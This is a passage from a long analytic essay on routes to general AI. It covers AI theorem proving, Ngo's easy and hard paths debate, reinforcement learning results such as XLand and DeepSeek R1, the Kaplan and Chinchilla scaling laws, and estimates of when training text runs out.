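Fortnow had his own doubts in 2022, when he wrote that machine learning seemed unable to learn simple arithmetic and that an AI able to fill in the details of his informal proofs was a long way off. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he hadn't imagined that AI would find the proofs itself within five years. He has given up predicting which theorem AI will prove next, but he still believes that P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, needs new techniques that AI won't come up with alone.

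This is a narrower version of the interpolation argument that places the limit at new techniques rather than new laws. The record so far gives it some support. OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in early October, but Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that the model had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given. None of the solutions brought P versus NP any closer. An outsider who sees only the successes could easily overestimate how general the ability is.

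However, limits of this kind have not lasted long. Fortnow's co-author Bill Gasarch had expected that AI would either improve on OpenAI's new method for multiplying matrices or fail to for a while, in which case he would start to suspect that the method was optimal. He wrote in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that it never occurred to him that anyone would prove it optimal. OpenAI proved this in late November. The same week, OpenAI and Anthropic both proved VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. That was less than a month after Fortnow's post, and people had expected this kind of result to require new techniques.

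Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, concluded from the Riemann proof that the methods behind it should make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He thought the result was harder to dismiss as a problem that happened to suit machines, because people had named it in advance as a warning sign. His condition about testing leaves delton137's argument strongest where ideas are hard to test. A system can use Lean to check proofs without risk and as often as needed. Testing a proposed law about pendulums requires an experiment with a real pendulum, and testing one about economies or diseases requires collecting years of data.

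## Would general AI come from reinforcement learning instead?

When OpenAI published GPT-3, some of the most famous successes in AI had come from reinforcement learning. DeepMind's AlphaZero had become superhuman at chess and Go by being rewarded only for winning. Reinforcement learning was the obvious alternative for people who doubted that text prediction could lead to general AI. But AlphaZero could only play board games, so researchers would have to find training tasks that taught skills a system could use on other tasks. In July 2020, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo asked how hard such tasks would be to find.

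### Easy paths and hard paths

Ngo used "environment" to mean whatever a model learns from, such as a game, a simulated world or a collection of text. He imagined a network that could be a general AI if its weights had the right values. Training changes the weights in small steps that improve the score. Whether training produces a general AI depends on how much better a general AI would score than a narrow specialist, and on whether small improvements lead to a general AI or stop at a specialist.

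The "easy paths" hypothesis is that many environments would lead a network to general intelligence in this way, while the "hard paths" hypothesis is that few would, even among complicated environments made up of many tasks. Ngo was very uncertain but thought people should take the hard paths hypothesis seriously.

Ngo's main evidence was the history of AI. People had expected chess to require general intelligence, but it didn't, and neither did Go or StarCraft. Each time, training produced a system that was useful only for the game. He thought this happened because training scores a model on particular tasks, and nobody has a principled way to reward it for solving them in ways that carry over to very different tasks.

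The natural objection is that evolution produced general intelligence without anyone designing its environment. Ngo replied that this is weak evidence because of a selection effect. Even if only one environment in a billion led to general intelligence, the people asking the question would all live in that one. Our existence shows that suitable environments are possible, but it is little evidence of how common they are.

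He suggested imagining that other animals had as many neurons as we do, with no added weight or energy use, and a hundred million years to evolve in their present bodies. He expected most of them to get better at what they already do but never reach advanced mathematics. Many are too solitary to need language or lack limbs suited to complex tools. He admitted that the selection effect weakens this argument too, since other animals share much of our evolutionary history.

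The selection effect removes a reason to believe in easy paths but isn't evidence for hard ones. The main evidence left is from games, which have fixed rules and a single way to win, so it isn't very surprising that training on them produced specialists. Text is much more varied. Ngo granted that, unlike our ancestors, a model trained on text doesn't have to invent language, but he still found it "pretty plausible" that training on language alone would level off before it produced reasoning. To learn to propose scientific theories, for example, a model might need thousands or millions of examples of theories.

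### The architecture or the task?

Steven Byrnes, who would soon publish his doubts about transformers, agreed with Ngo that GPT-3 was not a general AI, but he blamed its architecture rather than its environment. He caricatured both views. In his version of his own view, transformers can't reason, but a better design trained on exactly the same text would become a general AI. In his version of Ngo's, if a transformer trained on text can't reason, then predicting text probably doesn't require reasoning, and a better design would also fail to reason.

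Ngo accepted the caricature. He saw GPT-3's success with language, like a chess program's success at chess, as evidence that a system can do a task well without being able to reason, though he considered GPT-3 much weaker evidence. Rohin Shah also endorsed the caricature as his own view, but he would not rule out that scaling GPT-3 further would enable it to reason.

Gwern Branwen argued that researchers were short of computing power and good algorithms, not environments or other material to train on. Nobody had failed at Go for lack of a simulator. Agents still struggled with some of the 57 Atari games commonly used as a test, so adding another game would not have helped. OpenAI had not even used all the text it had collected for GPT-3.

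Ngo answered that this was the wrong comparison. Progress on existing environments may well depend on computing power, but even mastering those environments might not lead to general AI. He asked what researchers would do with algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times more computing power. If they wouldn't know what to train on, environments would eventually become the bottleneck. One possibility he suggested was marking which passages of GPT-3's training text contained good reasoning.

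GPT-3 had nevertheless moved both Ngo and Shah towards Branwen's position. Shah wrote that hard paths were a central reason he expected general AI later than many others in the field did, but that GPT-3's generality had made him think designing an environment might not be so difficult. Ngo agreed that the environment now seemed to matter less than he had thought. Both doubted text prediction less because text had proved a better environment than they had expected.

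### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues at DeepMind made the most ambitious case for reinforcement learning. They proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger must recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location. An agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles might eventually have to understand tides, persuade people to help and found a company. On this view, the abilities don't need separate training goals because, in a complex enough environment, they all help achieve a single goal.

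"Reward Is Enough" argues that language modelling alone would probably fall short, because people use language to get things done and its meaning depends on what is happening around the speaker. New situations, such as a new disease, may also call for language that no existing text contains. More generally, the paper argues that a fixed collection of data is enough only for problems that the data already largely solves. Recordings of squirrels gathering nuts, for example, are unlikely to show how to build a nut-harvesting machine. An agent that acts can find out where its knowledge is wrong and try something that nobody has done before.

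Silver and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, took nearly the opposite view from Ngo on the choice of environment. They expected some form of intelligence to emerge in many complex environments and under many rewards. But their main examples came from the natural world, where Ngo's selection effect applies, and from AlphaZero, which was Ngo's example of a specialist. They also did not guarantee how much experience an agent would need. This makes the hypothesis hard to test, because any failure could mean that the world was too simple or the training too short. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, objected to a different assumption, that a single number can serve as the reward.

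Byrnes described a more specific design in March 2021, in *My AGI Threat Model*. His agent has three parts that learn:

- a world model, which predicts what will happen;
- a value function, which judges how good that would be;
- a planner, which uses both to choose what to do.

A fourth part, which programmers write, calculates the reward. If the agent values a better microscope and notices that it would need a smaller laser to build one, the value function has to learn to value the laser too. Byrnes expected the other three parts to start from random weights and keep learning during use. He thought the human brain works roughly like this, which would mean that the design is possible and that neuroscientists as well as AI researchers might find it. He also predicted that most developers would use a very simple reward, such as "get correct answers on these math problems".

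Branwen had given an outsider's account of why DeepMind had not built GPT-3 itself. As far as Branwen could tell, the company held a "weak scaling hypothesis", in which general AI would need the right algorithms for each part of a mammal's brain, and developers would have to invent those one by one before scaling them up. Once they had an AI as general as a rat, reaching human level would take more of the same work. *Reward is enough* fits this account only partly, because it argues that one simple objective can replace many specialised ones.

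### XLand

DeepMind came closest to testing Ngo's question in July 2021. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated world that generates its own tasks. Each task combines a landscape containing objects, a goal for every player and a set of other players. The goals combine simple relations, such as being near, holding or seeing something, using "and", "or" and "not". In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is not to be seen. A game lasts 900 steps, or about two minutes, and a player earns one point for each step on which its goal is met. The agent sees the scene from its own position and knows its goal, but is never shown its score.

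The researchers used a program to filter out random tasks that were too easy or too hard for each agent at that stage, and adjusted the threshold for "too hard" as training went on. They trained five generations of agents, and each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent from the previous one. The first two generations earned reward for reaching a goal and then undoing it, which encouraged them to explore. In the last generation, each agent played roughly 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds.

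The final agent scored in 95% of test tasks it had never seen, and the other 5% were impossible even for a person. This was a low bar, because one point out of 900 counted as scoring. On a set of tasks the researchers designed by hand, it averaged 585 points, at least 65% of the maximum. It could play capture the flag without having practised it. When it had no ready solution, it often moved objects around until the goal was met and then stopped.

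The agent also failed at some tasks. It could build one ramp to reach a higher floor, but not the several ramps needed to climb more than one floor. It had never encountered an inescapable hole in training, and when it met a chasm, it fell in and got stuck. In another task, the other player followed the agent everywhere, but the agent never worked out that it only had to lead that player to a certain floor.

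These agents needed more than a varied environment. When Stooke and colleagues removed the task filter and the exploration reward, agents starting from scratch learned nothing useful. In later generations, removing just the filter lowered performance on the agents' weaker tasks by about 65%. This supports Ngo's point that a vast and varied environment may not be enough by itself. But the filter was an automatic program, so in XLand at least, the problem was fairly easy to fix.

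Daniel Kokotajlo called the XLand result the GPT-1 of goal-directed general AI. He expected that two more papers and a few more factors of ten in computing power would bring the equivalent of GPT-3. A commenter on LessWrong was less impressed, arguing that because the physics never changed, the agents had only shown that they could handle new layouts and goals, and that the goals used a very limited logic. The commenter added that the agents seemed better at noticing that they had succeeded than at planning how to succeed. Kokotajlo replied that humans also evolved under one set of physical laws, and offered to bet that agents ten times larger, trained ten times longer, would cope with a richer logic. The commenter answered that a Bronze Age blacksmith had to learn a great deal about materials that was not in his genes, and that XLand left out this kind of learning.

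The agents had to learn a lot from scratch, judging by readers' rough estimates. Marius Hobbhahn estimated that the network had about 3.5 million parameters, and Anson Ho estimated that training took 7.8 × 10^22 operations. GPT-3 had 50,000 times as many parameters, and its training took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations. So DeepMind used about a quarter as much computation as GPT-3's training required. The resulting agent could move blocks around but had no language and knew nothing of the world outside XLand.

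### Combining the two

Other people expected general AI to need both methods. In *Forecasting thread AI timelines* (2020), the researcher Ethan Perez described a three-stage route in which developers would build a language model with human-level language, then add vision, then add the ability to act, for example by navigating web pages. He gave the stages probabilities of 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, which multiply to a 25% chance of general AI from existing techniques. For the last stage, he preferred prompting the model with instructions, as people did with GPT-3, over putting it inside a larger system trained by reinforcement learning, which he thought could take a while to get working. He gave other concrete routes, such as training agents together in a simulated world, less than a 5% chance of succeeding first.

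Kokotajlo wrote that his reasoning was basically similar and put the chance at 30%. So his excitement about XLand a year later didn't mean he expected such agents to do everything alone.

Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the open research group EleutherAI, argued that a large enough transformer could be the world model for an otherwise simple and stupid reinforcement learning agent, as delton137 reported in *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*. The agent could then learn to do dangerous things quickly, because it would already have a model of how the world works. In Byrnes's design, one of the three learning parts would start with most of what people have written down instead of random weights. delton137 considered this argument important despite his own doubts.

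Branwen's 2020 essay described the largest version, an agent built on a transformer a hundred times the size of GPT-3. The transformer would be trained partly on robotics data, and the agent's tasks would include coding. Branwen's later verdict, "Roughly, yes", is fair about the overall plan. The planner fits least well, because Branwen expected it to resemble the one in DeepMind's MuZero. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried adding a related tree search when it trained its R1 model, but abandoned it. R1 instead plans in its written chain of thought.

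By 2022, it had become a standard assumption in safety research that developers would combine large predictive models with reinforcement learning. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, published on Cold Takes, assumes that training larger models with human feedback on more and harder tasks would eventually produce systems that advance science by themselves, with no change to the basic strategy. Ngo came to make a similar assumption. His 2024 conference paper with two co-authors assumes that developers would first train a large model by prediction and then fine-tune it by reinforcement learning on many computer-based tasks.

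### From human ratings to long tasks

Developers first used reinforcement learning on language models mainly to make them helpful. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2022, people ranked several answers to the same request. A second network learned to predict their rankings, and OpenAI then trained the language model to write answers that this network scored highly. The people judging the results preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. For the largest version, this stage used 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. So little training can't have taught the model much about the world, and it mostly changed how the model used what it had already learned.

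Human ratings are slow to collect, and a rater may prefer a convincing wrong answer to a clumsily written correct one. Developers don't need these ratings for problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, which it described in January 2025, on such problems, starting from an ordinary text predictor and giving it no examples of good reasoning. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. A program rewarded correct final answers and use of the right format, and training made the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. The model's accuracy on a set of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Byrnes had expected developers to use almost exactly this reward.

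The starting point matters here for the same reason that the task filter mattered in XLand. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, the model has nothing to learn from. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a system that guessed these numbers at random would be right about once in a thousand tries, and would get at least one correct answer in 16 attempts on only 1.6% of problems. A model that is right 15.6% of the time would do so on about 93% of problems, if we pretend that all problems are equally hard. A network with random weights would do much worse than random guessing, because it would hardly ever write a number at all. Training on text prediction first makes rewards common enough for the model to learn from.

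Developers then moved on to tasks that take many actions. In May 2025 OpenAI said that it had trained codex-1, a programming model, by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, where the model can run tests on its work until they pass. Each task needs an environment with a working copy of the software, realistic instructions and a reliable way to judge the result. Building these environments became an industry, and The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year.

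Reinforcement learning took up a growing share of the computing power used in training. DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours to turn its V3 model into R1, about 5% of the 2.8 million it had used to train V3. In December 2025 it said that the later training of its V3.2 model, which includes reinforcement learning, had used more than 10% as much computing power as the initial text prediction. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented the two stages as using about equal amounts. These figures don't measure exactly the same thing, but even the lowest is several times InstructGPT's share.

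### Does reward create abilities or draw them out?

If reinforcement learning only brings out what a text predictor can already do, then most of the ability of today's systems comes from text prediction. In 2025 researchers led by Yang Yue at Tsinghua University tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. With one attempt, models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the original text predictors. With enough attempts, often dozens or hundreds, the text predictors solved more problems. So the original models could already find the solutions, but only rarely. The training made them reliable but slightly narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

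This is strong evidence about the models they tested, most of which had fairly short training by later standards. Researchers at Nvidia got a different result the same year when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest, which suggests that short training on familiar mathematics is a poor test of what reinforcement learning can add.

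The distinction also becomes less useful as tasks get longer. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, all of which have to be right, and a model gets each step right 80% of the time. It will finish the task about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it will finish about 60% of the time. Only the trained model would be of any use for the task, even if every step was already within the original model's ability.

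### Who was right?

People who favoured reinforcement learning can point out that text prediction alone did not produce the systems that now do long tasks and prove theorems. Those systems needed practice with rewards, much as Silver and colleagues had argued. Ngo also looks more right about environments than he did in 2020. Branwen accurately described that year's bottleneck, but once companies had far more computing power, they began paying large sums for things to train on, as Ngo's thought experiment had suggested.

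People who favoured text prediction can reply that reinforcement learning has never been enough without it. No agent that started from random weights in a simulated world has become anything like a general AI, and the successful systems began with a language model. Branwen had borrowed a comparison from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which learning from unlabelled data is the cake and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. These proportions were about right for the computing power used to train InstructGPT. Grok 4 used about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, but the reinforcement learning still started from a pretrained language model.

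Agents like those in XLand may have lost for commercial reasons, so the comparison is not quite fair to them. In 2022 Branwen hoped for a successor to Gato, a DeepMind model that could chat, play games and control a robot arm. According to notes added in 2025 to *scaling hypothesis revisited*, this line of research ended when ChatGPT's success led Google to merge its AI laboratories and put DeepMind to work on Gemini, a competing language model. This is again an outsider's account, but if it is correct, nobody has found out how far such agents would have got with the funding that language models received.

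The dispute between Byrnes and Ngo has a clearer answer. DeepSeek kept the same transformer but changed its training task, and the model became much better at reasoning. Ngo and Shah would have expected this improvement if the training task was the obstacle, and it is hard to explain if the obstacle was the architecture. The result also counts against the claim that text prediction alone scales to general AI, while supporting the claim that general AI will include a language model.

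Ngo's worry about hard paths now applies to the second stage of training. A model that practises on mathematics and code might become better at thinking in general, or mainly at mathematics and code, as AlphaZero became better at Go. Because it starts with broad knowledge from text, it is much less likely than AlphaZero to become a pure specialist. But rewards are easiest to provide where a program can check the answer, and it is much harder to measure how much the training helps with work that a program can't check, such as deciding which scientific question is worth asking.

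## Would the supply of text run out first?

Ngo had asked whether developers would run out of useful environments to train on. The question is simpler for text prediction, because a model that needs more text to improve will stop improving when nobody can find more. Branwen had listed this among the reasons to doubt scaling. A mathematical version of the worry came from the same OpenAI paper that had made scaling look reliable.

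### Two laws in conflict

Kaplan and colleagues had fitted a law for data as well as one for computing power. The data law gives the lowest loss a transformer can reach on D tokens of text, however large the network:

L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

The compute law assumes that developers divide their computing power in the best way between a larger network and more text. Kaplan and colleagues thought most of any increase should go into the network. With ten times more computing power, they recommended a network about five times larger but only about twice as much text. The two laws then can't both hold forever, because the compute law predicts that the loss will fall quickly while the text grows slowly, and there is a limit to what any model can learn from a given amount of text.

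"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" shows the conflict in its own figures. With compute C in petaflop/s-days, its compute law predicts a loss of L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050, and the recommended amount of text is about 4 × 10^10 × C^0.26 tokens.

- For C = 1,000, the compute law gives a loss of 1.88. The recommended text is about 240 billion tokens, on which the data law allows a loss as low as 1.67, so there is no problem.
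- For C = 1,000,000, the compute law gives 1.33. The recommended text is about 1.5 trillion tokens, on which no model can get below 1.41.

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the laws would meet at around 10^4 petaflop/s-days, with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, but warned that each figure could be ten times too high or too low. With the rounded constants above, the laws meet nearer 10^5. They described the meeting point as many orders of magnitude away, but GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, already over a third of their central estimate.

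"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also offered a conjecture that would have been worse for scaling. Its laws for compute and data might meet at the point where a transformer has learned everything reliable that text contains, and the loss would then level off at about 1.7. GPT-3's scaling law already put that model's loss at 1.73.

### The quarry

Nostalgebraist had heavily emphasized this conflict. A second OpenAI paper on scaling then proposed a possible resolution, which he explained in November 2020 in *the scaling inconsistency*. He compared text to a quarry and the model to the machine that works it. A larger network learns more from each passage the first time it reads it, so for a while, enlarging the network takes less compute than training it for longer to get the same improvement. But the amount of information in the text still limits how much any network can learn from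 it.

Kaplan and colleagues' compute law relied on developers stopping training early, when the loss was still about 10% above the level the network would eventually reach, and using the compute saved to train a larger network. A large enough network gets closer than that in a single pass through the text. Beyond that size, this plan no longer works, and developers can lower the loss much further only by finding more text. In OpenAI's new graph, the smaller models were far from the limit set by the data law, but the full GPT-3 was already approaching it.

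Nostalgebraist stressed that this did not refute the scaling hypothesis. It meant that developers would have to scale up the data instead of the network, and he doubted they could for long. GPT-3 had processed 300 billion tokens, about 238 billion of them distinct. He gave the size of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as 410 billion tokens, and thought it was practically all the text there was. So he expected scaling on text alone would "not continue productively much past GPT-3", and that a smarter GPT-4 would have to learn from images or other data too.

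Branwen had pointed out that GPT-3 trained for only about half an epoch (an epoch is one full pass through the data), which agrees with nostalgebraist's count. OpenAI had collected about 500 billion tokens and sampled them unevenly, so GPT-3 trained on Wikipedia more than three times over but on less than half of the web pages. Using the rest of the text would only have doubled the supply.

A commenter on the post gave a better reply by pointing out that other large and varied collections existed. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, also contains arguments, bug reports and banned books. Nostalgebraist answered that a general crawl of the web covers subjects the researchers would never have thought of, and that they would lose this variety if they had to find collections one by one.

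He had also badly underestimated the web. The 410 billion tokens were what OpenAI had kept after filtering part of Common Crawl. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024) that the whole archive holds about 130 trillion tokens, over 300 times as many. Much of that is junk, but a tenth of it would still be over 50 times the distinct text that GPT-3 was trained on. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens.

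### Chinchilla

By then, DeepMind had changed how much text people thought larger models needed. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) asked how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between parameters and tokens. They trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. With ten times more computing power, a developer should make the network about 3.2 times larger and use 3.2 times more text. They read Kaplan and colleagues as recommending a network 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times more text.

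They explained the disagreement partly by the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. Developers lower it during training, and the loss drops as they do. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, so they estimated the results of short runs from measurements taken partway through longer ones, before most of this drop. Many of their networks also had fewer than 100 million parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the disagreement to these small sizes combined with their decision not to count the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a small network.

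Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to their results, with N for parameters and D for tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the loss from using a finite network, and the third is the loss from using finite training text. For GPT-3, N^0.34 is about 6,650, so the size term is 406.4 / 6,650, or 0.06. D^0.28 is about 1,635, so the data term is 0.25. The table compares GPT-3 with two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla.

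| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

(These losses aren't comparable with the 1.73 from GPT-3's own scaling law, because DeepMind used different text and split it into different tokens.)

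Ten times as many parameters would have lowered GPT-3's loss by 0.03, while ten times as much text would have lowered it by 0.12. Even an infinitely large network would have lowered the loss by only 0.06, less than three times as much text would have. OpenAI had built a network far too large for its data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of GPT-3's size needed around 4 trillion tokens.

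DeepMind built Chinchilla to test this. It used about as much computing power as Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on over four times as much text. On the MMLU exam questions, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. Human forecasters had expected the best model of June 2023 to reach 63.4%. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in only four of the 57 subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Some subjects have only about a hundred questions, so a few of these results could easily be chance rather than a sign that more text helps least with reasoning. A more general weakness is that DeepMind could afford only this one comparison at full size.

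The result removed the conflict between Kaplan and colleagues' two laws but made the shortage of text more serious. A thousandfold increase in computing power required about six times more text under Kaplan and colleagues' plan, but requires 32 times more under Hoffmann and colleagues', because the text has to grow with the square root of the computing power. A network with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters would need 216 trillion.

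In July 2022 nostalgebraist set out the consequences in a widely read post, *chinchilla's wild implications*. He argued that data, not size, now limited language models, and that developers had wasted their effort on ever larger networks. He also found it surprisingly hard to learn from published papers how much usable text was left, and suspected that good general text was already running short. He had predicted something close to this in 2020, but now experiments supported it.

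### Corrections to the formula

The constants above are the ones Hoffmann and colleagues published, but they don't fit the data well. In the same paper, the researchers used two other methods to estimate how much text a model needs. For a network with 67 billion parameters, those methods give 1.5 and 1.7 trillion tokens, while the formula gives 4.1 trillion. DeepMind chose Chinchilla's size with the two lower estimates in mind.

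*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt by researchers at the institute Epoch AI, reconstructed the original data from the published graphs and fitted the formula again. The stated margins of error had been so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs. The new fit is

L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

The corrected fit agrees with the other two methods. For Gopher's computing power, it gives an optimal size of about 70 billion parameters, the size DeepMind chose. For GPT-3, the size term stays at 0.06, but the data term falls from 0.25 to 0.13. Epoch AI's *chinchilla scaling* lists nostalgebraist's 2022 post among the works that relied on the faulty fit.

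His main conclusion still holds, since ten times more text would have helped GPT-3 more than twice as much as ten times more parameters. But a more dramatic conclusion, that even an infinitely large network trained on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would do worse than Chinchilla, does not. With the published constants, such a network would have a slightly higher loss than Chinchilla, 1.94 against 1.937, but with the corrected constants it would have a lower one, 1.95 against 1.97. So size could make up for scarce text more than readers of the original paper had reason to think, although only at an absurd cost.

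The Chinchilla paper's recommended ratio of text to parameters has held up better than its formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the paper is ambiguous about the sizes of its models, by up to 15%, but that this hardly affects the ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still gives the ratio as about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3.

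### Counting the web

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, expected high-quality text such as books and Wikipedia to run out before 2026, and the rest of the web to last until between 2030 and 2050. They dropped this distinction in the 2024 revision of their paper because researchers had since found that carefully filtered web pages could train a model better than hand-picked collections.

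The revised estimate of supply starts with Google's index, which is estimated to hold about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so the index holds about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number gives a middle estimate of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

They then judged that between 10% and 40% of the text was good enough to use, and that training on it repeatedly could be worth up to five times as much text. These two adjustments nearly cancel out, leaving an effective supply of about 400 trillion tokens.

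The largest training sets of 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing by a factor of 2.4 each year. At that rate, demand would reach 400 trillion tokens in a little over four years. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a forecast of computing power, under which growth slows after about 2030. Their middle estimate for when a single model would use the whole supply was 2028, and they thought it would probably happen between 2026 and 2032.

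The supply of text could run out a year earlier if developers train models on more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends. Many do, because the ratio minimises only the compute used in training, and a smaller model takes less compute to run. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters, on nearly a hundred times the recommended amount.

Even if text ran out in 2028, models could be scaled up a great deal first. By then, training would use about 5 × 10^28 operations, some 160,000 times as many as for GPT-3. That would be enough to train a model with about 20 trillion parameters on 400 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' published formula gives such a model a loss of 1.74, compared with 2.00 for GPT-3 and a minimum of 1.69. Scaling would therefore close about 85% of the gap between GPT-3's loss and the minimum before the text ran out. The corrected formula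 gives nearly 90%.

This extrapolates to about a thousand times beyond the experiments, so the percentages are very rough. But they suggest that running out of text would stop scaling near the end, rather than soon after GPT-3. Scaling would stop among the last small reductions in loss, which Branwen thought were the most valuable.

### More from the same text, or other data

The simplest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text more than once. In 2023 experiments that Villalobos and colleagues used for their estimate, Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on an equal amount of new text. The benefit shrinks after that, and they put the largest possible gain at between 3 and 15 times. This is good evidence that repetition can extend the supply modestly, but not that it can do so indefinitely.

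Nostalgebraist had expected GPT-4 to need images and video. GPT-4 did learn from images as well as text, but probably not because text had run short. Its training set would have been about 13 trillion tokens if OpenAI followed the Chinchilla ratio. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web's images are worth about 300 trillion tokens and its video about 1,350 trillion. Together, that is about three times the raw text on the web. But demand for data is growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, so adding all of it would delay the shortage by less than two years, even if a model learned as much from a minute of video as from its equivalent in text. Private messages and social media posts would add about a year and a half, but using them would gravely violate users' privacy.

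Synthetic data, which models write themselves, has no such limit. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by early 2024, or over 36 trillion a year. But a model can't easily learn anything new from its own writing. When researchers trained each new model only on the output of the one before, rare patterns disappeared and the text became more uniform and less realistic. Adding human text reduces the damage. Villalobos and colleagues called the evidence on synthetic data mixed but still considered it one of the most promising ways around the shortage.

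Training on synthetic data works best where something other than the model can check the result. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned to solve olympiad geometry problems entirely from synthetic examples that a program had derived by strict rules. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code works for the same reason, because checking the answers adds information that was not in the model's own text. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues thought it unclear whether this would work for ordinary writing, which is harder to check.

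Developers can also look for ways to make models learn more from each token. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that improved methods reduce the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of about 2.5 each year, partly through better use of data. Nobody knows how much of the improvement comes from better use of data, but if most of it does, that alone could keep up with the growth in demand for data. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to get past the shortage. In 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that a lack of data would halt scaling at only 10%.

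### The supply in 2025 and 2026

Some developers still publish how much text they use. In April 2025, Meta said it had trained its Llama 4 models on more than 30 trillion tokens of text, images and video, twice as many as Llama 3. The same month, Alibaba said it had trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages. This is slightly ahead of the trend that Villalobos and colleagues projected, but under a tenth of the effective supply.

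The comparison overstates the supply, though, because the 400 trillion counts repeated readings of the same text. By their estimate, there are only about 50 to 200 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text, and 36 trillion is already most of the lower figure.

Developers also acted as if good text was scarce. For Qwen3's training data, Alibaba used one model to extract text from PDF documents and others to write textbooks, questions and code. Branwen had criticised OpenAI for leaving PDFs out of GPT-3's training data. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had a model reword passages before training Kimi K2, released in July 2025. In a test of factual recall, a model trained once on each of ten reworded versions answered 28.9% of questions correctly, compared with 23.8% for one trained ten times on the original. Rewording made scarce text more useful but could not replace it, because it added no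 facts.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the earliest believers in scaling, told a conference in December 2024 that training on ever more internet text would end because there is only one internet. By then developers had begun putting more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, which is limited by the supply of good tasks. This shift makes it hard to test the worry that text would run out. The leading American companies don't publish the size of their training sets, so an outsider can't tell whether they have used most of the web's good text or have only found better uses for their computing power.

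## Can a next-word predictor pursue a goal through a long task?

GPT training gives feedback one word at a time, as orthonormal pointed out in *Developmental Stages of GPTs*, and more text would not change that. AlphaZero learned from the results of whole games, so its training could reward a sacrifice whose benefit came thirty moves later.

Doubters drew several conclusions from this that are easy to confuse. One was that a text predictor can't plan, which means choosing a step now for the sake of later ones. Another was that it can't keep to a task for days or weeks. Some also thought it would have no goals that outlast a single reply. A system can have some of these abilities without having all of them. A chess program plans well but has no goal after the game ends, and a thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees for years without planning.

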